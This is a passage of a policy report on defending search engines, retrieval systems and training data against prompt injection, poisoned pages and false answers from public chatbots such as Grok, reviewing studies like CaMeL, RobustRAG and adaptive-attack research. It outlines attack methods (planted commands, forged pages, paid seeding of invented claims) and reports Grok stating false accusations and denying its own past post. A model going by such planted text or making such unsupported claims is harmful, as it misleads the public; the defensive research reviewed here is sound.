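Developers have tried to train models to make this distinction. In *SecAlign* (2025), Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues trained models to prefer answers that followed the user's request over answers that followed a command planted in the accompanying text, and reported that attacks then succeeded less than 10% of the time. Such figures may not hold when attackers adapt to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

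A developer can also build the separation into the system around the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out. A second model reads the outside text but cannot take actions. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks uses that break the rules. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for a system without the defense.

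CaMeL protects what a system does more than what it writes, but for a reply bot the harm is the false text itself. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that a planted command could still make the system summarize an email falsely, as long as no forbidden action followed.

Neither approach would reliably have stopped the accusation against Elon Musk in August 2026, which involved no hidden command. Grok would have had to judge whether the claim was true, and the only source for it was the people asking. Ignoring requests found in a profile would inconvenience users less than ignoring those in quoted posts, since someone who wants the bot to answer a question in another person's post would have to repeat it.

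### Claims the bot should not make in public

A public-facing bot should decline to state an unsupported claim as fact, even when a user asks it to. A user who requests a false statement in a private chat knows where it came from, but other readers of a public page may see only the answer, and a crawler may save the answer without the question.

This rule would have covered the accusation against Musk and the apology that a user requested in January 2026. For the apology, a narrower rule would also have been enough: Grok never announces what its own company regrets or plans to fix. That rule would be easy to write and would restrict users very little. If the bot writes fiction or satire on request, the reply itself should say so, because a screenshot of the reply would leave out a label elsewhere in the thread.

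The broader rule, a strict requirement to name or link to a source, would have changed or blocked about seven in ten of the Grok answers examined in *Fact-check?*. It would also require the bot to call some true claims unconfirmed in the first hours of a news story, when people most want an answer.

There is some evidence that checking helps. In the ETH Zurich tests, Grok rejected a false report of a death when the question led it to look for news coverage. But searching is a poor safeguard in a data void, so the bot needs to be able to answer that it found no independent source. That would have been a suitable answer to Daniel Griffin's question about a paper Claude Shannon never wrote.

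### Links and commands in the bot's output

A site should scan the links in its bot's replies as carefully as those in its ads. Such a scan might have stopped many of the replies in which Grok posted links that X kept out of promoted posts. A simpler rule would bar the bot from posting links under promoted posts, since X had already barred links from the posts themselves.

Scanning slows down a bot that usually replies within seconds, and it will sometimes block a harmless site. It can also fail, because attackers may show a scanner a different page from the one people see, as Push Security found in the fake ChatGPT outage campaign.

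Shared conversations also need a check for dangerous commands. When Kaspersky asked ChatGPT about the instructions on one malicious shared page, it said they were unsafe, so a similar check when a user creates a public link might catch such pages before anyone else reads them. But one correct answer is weak evidence, and the check would also produce false alarms, because installing legitimate software sometimes involves pasting in a command.

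### The bot's earlier posts

A bot should not treat its own earlier posts as evidence. If Grok misidentifies a video on Monday and finds that reply in a search on Tuesday, its second answer may look better supported than the first, even though there is no new evidence. The bot can still use its old posts to answer questions about what it said.

xAI's prompt change of July 2025 only partly meets this standard. The line about "past Grok", as Willison quotes it, goes on to discuss preferences, so it seems to cover opinions and not factual claims such as where someone filmed a fire. The other line, which bans searching, covers only questions about Grok itself.

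That second line would have stopped the surname loop. Filtering posts by Grok's account out of its search results would not have, because the model found a meme that other people had spread. The filter would, however, catch ordinary factual errors in Grok's own replies, which the prompt misses. X could apply it easily because it knows which posts come from the account, but paraphrases and news articles would still get through.

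The ban on searching may also lead Grok to give false answers when someone has a good reason to ask what it posted on July 8, because it can't look the posts up. The web version of Grok had already denied one of the posts before xAI changed the prompt. xAI seems to have regarded prompt changes as an incomplete fix. According to The Decoder, it said on July 13 that it was also working on "a fix to the underlying model". It had published no system card for Grok 4 at the time, so outsiders could judge little beyond the wording of the prompt.

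### Why blocking a crawler can leave a page in search

A site's owner can discourage indexing in two ways that people often confuse. One is to use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to fetch certain pages. The other is to add a noindex tag to a page's code, or to the information sent with the page, to ask search engines not to list it.

Blocking a page in robots.txt can defeat a noindex tag on it, because a crawler has to fetch the page to read the tag. The search engine may still find the page's address through a link elsewhere and list it. Search Engine Journal's *Google on Robots.txt* reports that Martin Splitt of Google advises against combining the two for this reason, and notes that such a listing would contain only limited information.

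| Robots.txt | Noindex tag | Likely result in Google |
|---|---|---|
| Allows the crawler | No | Google may list the page |
| Allows the crawler | Yes | Google drops the page after reading the tag |
| Blocks the crawler | No | The address may still appear if other sites link to it |
| Blocks the crawler | Yes | The same, because Google never reads the tag |

The noindex tag is the better choice for bot answers that people share by link. According to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*, Google drops a tagged page from its results even if other sites link to it. xAI could have kept shared Grok conversations out of Google if it had put tags that Google could read on them from the start. Anthropic said it doesn't give search engines a list of conversations, but that alone is weaker protection.

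Google warns that some other search engines may interpret the tag differently. The tag also governs search listings, so a program collecting training text may ignore it. Robots.txt is the usual way to block such programs, and it can name particular crawlers, so a site could block training crawlers while letting search crawlers in to read the tag. Both methods depend on the crawler's compliance, and neither removes copies from the Internet Archive.

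### Private defaults for shared conversations

The safest default is to limit a shared conversation to people who have the link, with a noindex tag on the page and a clear notice that anyone with the link can read it. The user would have to choose separately to make the page searchable.

This default mainly protects people who share a conversation without realizing who might find it. It is unclear how much a warning helps. OpenAI gave one and xAI did not, but the numbers of exposed conversations aren't comparable, because the companies had different numbers of users and reporters counted the pages differently.

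An adversary, however, would choose to make the page searchable. To prevent deliberate seeding, a company has to remove that option, as OpenAI did in 2025, or review pages before search engines can list them. Removing the option is easy, but it also hides useful conversations that users wanted others to find. It would probably not have stopped the malware campaigns that used shared chats, since most people reached those chats through ads.

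### Labels that readers can see

Answers should carry a visible label identifying them as AI-written and, where true, unchecked. Disclosing only that an AI wrote them may do little on X, where people already know that Grok is a bot. Some trust it for that reason, and authority laundering depends on that trust.

Labels are easy to add, but there is little evidence that they would have prevented the known incidents. Anthropic displays the notice "Content is user-generated and unverified" on published artifacts, according to Huntress, but the fake Claude download page still led people to install malware. Labels can also be lost when another site copies the answer. When Google took its snippet about melted eggs from Quora, a notice beside the answer would have helped searchers only if Google had copied it too.

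### Marks that software can read

Machine-readable marks, such as metadata attached to a file or a watermark in the content itself, are meant to help with this problem. Metadata is lost when someone copies plain text out of a page. A text watermark may survive if the copied passage is long, because it is a pattern in the choice of words that software can detect.

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put such marks on their output and make it detectable as AI-generated. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until December 2. That deadline has just passed, so older systems must now comply too. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever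 is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

A voluntary code of practice on how to comply requires a watermark in free-form text only when it is longer than 200 tokens, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). A Grokipedia article or a long shared conversation would therefore need a watermark, but a typical Grok reply of under 450 characters, or roughly 110 tokens in English, would not. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* notes that the code acknowledges a watermark may be less reliable even in longer text.

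The code also gives companies until February 2, 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Until then, a search engine checking a page may have to try each company's detector separately. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but does not list Grok's developer under any of its recent names. The developer still has to obey the law, and would have to show regulators that it complies by other means.

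A mark can also be lost before the bot's answer reaches the reader. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) notes that the code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata, and that it is unclear who would be liable if someone stripped the marks from a deepfake and spread it.

### Who has to label a bot's answer

The EU's rules on visible notices apply differently to each kind of public-facing bot. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list bots on social networks among the systems that must disclose that they are AI to the people they interact with. This duty covers people who interact with the bot directly but not those who read AI output passed on by someone else, a group that seems to include readers of shared conversations.

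Under a separate duty, an organization that uses AI to produce text informing the public on matters of public interest must label that text unless a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission gives the example of a website that posts AI-written articles on EU policy without human review. Grokipedia's political articles appear to fit this example closely. But text published before August 2, 2026 needs no label, which exempts much of what Grokipedia had already published.

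Replies on X are harder to classify. The labeling duty exempts people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which would cover most users who tag Grok. If the law treats the company running Grok's account as the one using the system, that company would have to label the reply. A company that only hosts other people's AI text has no such duty, although the Commission encourages it to preserve any marks.

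China's rules go further on copied answers. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require a visible label in files that users download, copy or export from an AI service, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The rules took effect on September 1, 2025. People who publish AI content online must also declare it and use the platform's labeling tool, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025).

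According to an AI-generated summary accompanying Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025), the Chinese company Zhipu AI's chatbot Qingyan now adds a disclaimer to text that users copy. Such a disclaimer would have appeared with ChatGPT's text about Kenya on Matt Mazur's site unless he had deleted it. But Google quoted the site even though it was openly a collection of ChatGPT's output.

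These marks identify who or what produced a text, not whether it is true. They would help an investigator trace a claim to a bot or a developer exclude AI text from a dataset, but a system that accepts AI text could still repeat a false sentence.

### What to do after a false answer appears

A company that finds a damaging falsehood in its bot's public answers should work through these steps in order, but should take down malware or a dangerous accusation as soon as it has saved a copy.

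1. Preserve the record. The company should save the answer, the whole thread, any profile or picture the bot read, the search results it received, and the versions of the model and system prompt. Without these, outsiders can't check a claim that users manipulated the bot, such as the one Musk made in November 2025. Keeping this much data costs storage and creates privacy risks, so access should be limited. The EU code treats internal logging as optional, Freshfields reports.

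2. Correct or remove the post. Removal suits harmful commands and false accusations. For a harmless factual error, a correction may work better, because it gives search engines an accurate page to use. It should begin with the true statement and avoid repeating the false one word for word, given what happened to Griffin's disclaimer. If the company removes the post, it should leave a notice in its place.

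3. Request removal from indexes. Google says its crawler may take months to revisit an unimportant page, but a site's owner can ask for a new crawl or use a separate process for urgent removals. If the page stays online, the owner should add a noindex tag and leave the page open to crawlers. John Mueller of Google gave the same advice in 2021, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Other search engines and web archives need their own requests.

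4. Test other AI systems for the claim. Testers should ask neutral questions, since a leading question can produce the same error independently. They should look for details that appeared only in the original answer, and repeat the questions over several days or weeks, since some services keep citing a page after its removal. If another company's system repeats the claim, the tester should send that company the saved evidence.

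5. Publish what happened. The account should explain what the bot got wrong, how long the answer was online, where else it appeared and what the company changed. People should write it and publish it away from the bot's own account, so that readers don't confuse it with a generated reply.

Most of the known cases lack the fourth step, which is partly why there is so little evidence of absorption. The testing takes staff time and can't prove that no system has absorbed the claim.

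### Search engines and public scrutiny

Hiding a bot's answers from search engines also makes its mistakes and corrections harder to find. Google's listings helped reporters discover the exposed Grok and Claude conversations, and people noticed the false answer about Kenya because it appeared in a search result. A company could use noindex tags or quick deletion to avoid embarrassment while saying it was fighting misinformation.

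But a page can be public without being in a search index. Anyone who can open a Grok reply on X can still read, quote and criticize it, even if Google doesn't list it. Researchers have also studied Grok through large samples of posts on X, which don't depend on Google. Search engines are also unreliable for oversight because they leave out many pages and don't record which answers a company has changed.

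This reply is weaker for shared conversations. No public thread leads to them, so outsiders may be unable to find one that search engines don't list. The reply also assumes that the company keeps giving researchers access. A better arrangement would be a public archive of the bot's posts on the company's own site, with noindex tags, a search box and a record of corrections and deletions. It should exclude private conversations that users chose to share. The archive would cost money and still expose some falsehoods to crawlers that ignore the tags, but a company that wants to keep its bot's answers out of Google should have to offer something like it.

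## Defenses in search, retrieval and training

Search companies and model developers usually have to decide how to treat a bot's false answer on the open web without knowing that a bot wrote it. They can exclude certain kinds of pages, compare pages, or warn the model that reads them. Researchers have tested several of these defenses, but not against a public-facing bot's own posts.

### Leaving out pages that anyone can edit

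The bluntest rule is to ignore user-generated content, meaning text that ordinary account holders can add to a site. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech used simulated comments to get invented names into 22–37% of reports. They also tested the rule on Co-STORM, one of their three research agents, by running the same 176 questions with and without a block on eight large platforms.

| Average per question | All sources | Eight platforms blocked |
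|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Variety of sources (higher is more varied) | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The rule stops any attack that depends on a blocked site. According to the paper's abstract, the rule also makes reports worse, but the measured loss of quality was tiny. A language model assigned the quality scores, and the researchers caution that such scores mostly reflect how well the agent writes. The scores may not reflect the loss of first-hand advice from forums, which can be the best evidence on questions such as how to cancel a subscription. Co-STORM also didn't run extra searches to replace the missing pages, so a design that did might lose less quality.

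A fixed list of platforms misses some sources. Thomas Germain's hot-dog hoax was on his own website, and a list of social platforms might not include Grokipedia or shared chatbot conversations. When Liu and colleagues tried posting on 22 sites connected with AI-search citations, 18 published the posts within minutes or with no visible review. A search company could run the same test on the sites it cites most, and exclude those that are easiest to post on only for medical and financial questions, where a false answer does the most harm.

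### Detecting planted or AI-written text

A finer filter would remove only the planted text. Many detectors use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a passage, because some older attacks on retrieval systems produced garbled text. Zhang and colleagues tested three such detectors on 300 snippets with planted text and 300 ordinary ones of similar length. The detectors' AUROC scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.68, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

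The planted text was slightly more fluent than what people had written, so a filter that removed surprising text would discard honest forum posts and keep the planted ones.

Attempts to filter out AI-written text face the same difficulty. Binoculars, one of the three detectors, is designed to recognize such text but scored only 0.65. The test was hard because the snippets were short and mixed the planted words with ordinary posts. Binoculars might do better on a whole Grokipedia article. But even a perfect detector wouldn't identify falsehoods, since AI-written pages can be accurate and people wrote the jokes about eating rocks and putting glue on pizza.

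Checking the finished report didn't work either. Reports with a planted name closely resembled the clean reports on the same questions, because one extra recommendation changes little. A real service would also have no clean copy to compare against.

Another option is to have a language model judge each snippet. The Cornell Tech team calculated that judging only user-generated content would add 7–11% to the number of times an agent calls a model, and that judging everything would add 33–61%. The team did not calculate how much planted text this would catch.

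### Counting copies of one origin once

A search system could also require two independent sources before stating a claim as fact. Two pages are independent only if they got the claim from different places.

Suppose someone asks when Little Quennock's umbrella museum opened, and the search returns ten pages. Four of them say 1911:

- a thread in which a bot gave that date
- a blog post quoting the bot
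- an automated news site's rewrite of the blog post
- a list of unusual museums that relied on the news site

The other six pages discuss umbrellas or other museums and never mention Little Quennock, so a system that counts pages finds four in favor of 1911 and none against. All four pages lead back to the same bot reply, so a system that counts origins finds only one, and the claim fails the two-source rule.

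AI search often treats pages that share an origin as independent support. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's AI assistant, that had all passed the service's own check for correctness. Of these, 85 (33.2%) cited several pages that did not provide independent support, and another 32 ignored a conflict between sources. A test of accuracy alone would miss the lack of independent support, which does harm only when the shared origin is wrong.

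The researchers then trained a small model to judge whether an answer's sources were independent and whether the answer handled disagreements properly. The model was right in 83.9% of 1,160 test cases they had constructed, up from 38.3% before training. They used this judge to train a second model that wrote answers from fixed sets of pages.

The second model improved overall, but less on independence. Among its answers that cited more than one supporting source, the share that failed the independence check fell from 43% to 35%, according to the published counts. Some failures were unavoidable, because no honest answer can pass if every supporting page has the same origin.

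Tracing a claim to its origin is hard even for a careful investigator, because pages often paraphrase the claim without linking to its source, and the original may have disappeared. Zhao and colleagues' judge receives only the pages that the search returned, so it can't look elsewhere for an earlier page.

Posts with different wording can also come from one person. The marketing vendor that Liu and colleagues hired charged $14 and put 13 posts about one invented topic on five platforms within 28 minutes. A system that looked for links or copied sentences might count those posts as several sources, although one customer bought them all. Two bots can even make the same mistake independently, and then there is no common page to find.

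The two-source rule also has a drawback, because many true claims have a single origin, such as a company's earnings or a village museum's opening hours. A system that suppressed every such claim would be much less useful. The system should instead name the origin, for example by answering that a chatbot on X gave the date as 1911 and that no independent source confirms it.

### Answering from each page separately

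An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the retrieved pages together, so one bad page can affect how the model uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defense called RobustRAG, in which the model first answers the question from each page separately.

In one version, software then counts how many of these separate answers contain each keyword and discards the rare keywords. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the pages again. If all ten pages produce an answer to a short factual question, a keyword has to appear in at least two of the answers to be kept. A single bad page therefore can't get its own false name or date into the final answer, however often the page repeats it. A second version limits each page's influence on every word the model writes.

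Because these limits are strict, the researchers could calculate the most harm a bad page could do. Their main tests allowed one bad page among ten. RobustRAG was certain to correctly answer 26–38% of short factual questions and 69–71% of multiple-choice questions, whatever the bad page contained and even if the attacker knew how the defense worked.

The remaining answers could still be right, but the researchers couldn't prove that they would be. On short questions, the success rate of planted falsehoods like those in *PoisonedRAG* fell from 37–80% to 3–15%. Accuracy without an attack stayed close to that of an ordinary system in most tests.

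Xiang and colleagues calculated the guarantee for test questions whose answers they already knew, so people searching a live service can't use it to check whether a particular answer is safe. RobustRAG was 1.16 to 3.65 times slower than ordinary RAG. The researchers left questions that require combining facts from several pages to later work.

The protection weakens as the number of bad pages grows, and the guarantee disappears when five of the ten are bad. It holds only if honest pages with useful information outnumber the bad ones, and the museum example has no such honest pages. RobustRAG ignores pages from which the model can't answer, so it discards the six unrelated pages and keeps the four copies, which all give 1911. Even one copy would be enough, because a keyword needs to appear in fewer answers when fewer pages produce an answer. The defense therefore suits well-documented subjects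 but offers little protection in a data void.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that keeps more of the information on the pages. The model again answers from each page separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are the same size, it chooses the one with higher-ranked pages. The first model then reads the chosen pages in full.

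Their main guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are bad. The chance of excluding every bad page then approaches 100% as the number of pages grows, provided that the second model rarely makes mistakes. The more pages there are, the lower its error rate must be. With 80 honest pages out of 100, it would have to wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers in fewer than about 0.6% of comparisons. The model they used got about 9% of items wrong on a standard test. That figure includes other kinds of mistake, but it suggests that the condition would be hard to meet.

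ReliabilityRAG would also accept the museum claim, because the four copies agree and no page contradicts them. Both methods count pages without checking whether they share an origin. If the system first merged pages with a common origin, the four copies would count as one, which would help whenever accurate pages also covered the subject. Neither team tested this combination.

### Warning the model about known attacks

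A developer can also describe known attacks in the model's instructions. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this defense with others in a November study of search agents, which look up information over several steps. The researchers added a forged page to the search results and counted an attack as successful if the agent relied on that page or refused to answer because of the conflict it created.

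Filters based on keywords or perplexity made almost no difference. RobustRAG helped only moderately, perhaps because many of the questions required facts from several pages. Warning the agent worked best. The researchers described attack patterns they had already seen and told it to be more skeptical of pages that matched them and to check those pages against others.

Warnings reduced the average success rate of one fixed attack from 55.7% to 37.5% across five models and three sets of questions. The benefit varied greatly by model. For GLM-5.1, warnings reduced the share of answers that relied on the forged page from 28–52%, depending on the question set, to 5–6%. For Qwen-Turbo, the share fell from 58–70% to 39–45%.

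Warnings were much less effective when the attacks adapted to them. The attacks' average success rate stayed between 60.5% and 64.9% even though the researchers kept updating the warnings. Real developers would probably do worse, because the warnings in the study covered all the attack methods then in use.

Many of these successes were refusals. In the first round of adaptive attacks, warnings cut the share of answers that relied on the forged page from about 27% to 17% on average across the published results. Refusals fell only from 48% to 44%. A refusal fails the person asking, but it gives other systems no false claim to repeat. The researchers had told the agents to refuse whenever pages clearly contradicted one another, so different instructions might have led to more correct answers or more false ones. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made the agents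 easier to mislead.

For falsehoods that begin with public-facing bots, a warning could explain that a page quoting a chatbot is not independent evidence. That seems sensible but is untested. Telling a model to check other pages also won't help much if there are no accurate pages to find.

### Cleaning the training data

Model developers have more time to examine text than a search service does, but they also have far more text to examine. Graf and colleagues' rates imply that about 4% of the comments on crawled pages would survive cleaning. They also tested a filter that removes duplicate documents, but it made no difference to how many comments survived. The filter compares whole documents, so it would probably miss the same comment on two otherwise different pages. A filter that compared passages might catch exact copies of a bot's reply, but not paraphrases.

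Rewriting pages in cleaner prose removed most gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the claims that Graf and colleagues had planted as questions and answers. Nearly half of the surviving claims lost that format, which was evidence of where they came from. Developers should therefore look for bot answers before rewriting the text, while it may still look like a chatbot conversation.

Graf and colleagues suggest three other measures, none of which they tested:

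- Separate comments from a page's main text, then remove them or filter them more strictly. This could catch a bot's reply below someone else's post, but not a Grokipedia article, where the bot wrote the main text.
- Give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers could extend this to addresses known to contain bot answers, such as Grok's account and shared conversations.
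- Compare copies of a page from different dates and flag new comments. This would miss a falsehood on a new page, which has no earlier copy.

All three would also discard useful text, including forum answers from people who know a subject well. Stricter default settings in website software could reduce the problem earlier. Changing them in WordPress could affect many sites at once, since it was present on about 85% of the pages where the researchers detected comments.

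### An order of priority for developers

Search companies should begin with data voids, because most of the successful hoaxes used them and comparing pages doesn't help when every relevant page is wrong. Model developers should begin with known bot accounts and websites, which are easier to identify than AI-written text in general.

| Priority | Measure | Who should act | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
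| 1 | Name the origin of a claim that has only one, or show no AI summary | Search companies | Reasoned proposal |
| 2 | Keep known bots' public answers out of training data, and check before rewriting pages | Model developers | Reasoned proposal |
| 3 | Count pages with a common origin once | Search companies | Partly tested, with a trained judge on constructed cases |
| 4 | Exclude easily edited sites for medical and financial questions | Search companies | Blocking tested on one agent; limiting it by topic is a proposal |
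| 5 | Warn models about known attacks and keep the warnings current | Both | Tested; much weaker against attacks that adapt |
| 6 | Merge copies, then answer from each page separately | Search companies | Separate answers tested; merging first is a proposal |
| 7 | Filter comments separately and compare older copies of pages | Model developers | Untested proposals |

The first two measures rank highest despite the lack of tests because they are fairly easy to implement and address the most likely routes. Naming the origin would still allow a true claim with one source to appear, and a developer can exclude a known account without judging each of its posts. Neither measure would catch a bot's claim once someone had reworded it and published it elsewhere without attribution.

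Search companies should also reopen a page shortly before citing it, since several services kept citing Liu and colleagues' posts after the researchers had deleted them. This proposal is also untested, and the extra check would slow some answers.

Detectors of AI-written text are not in the table because they performed so poorly on short passages.
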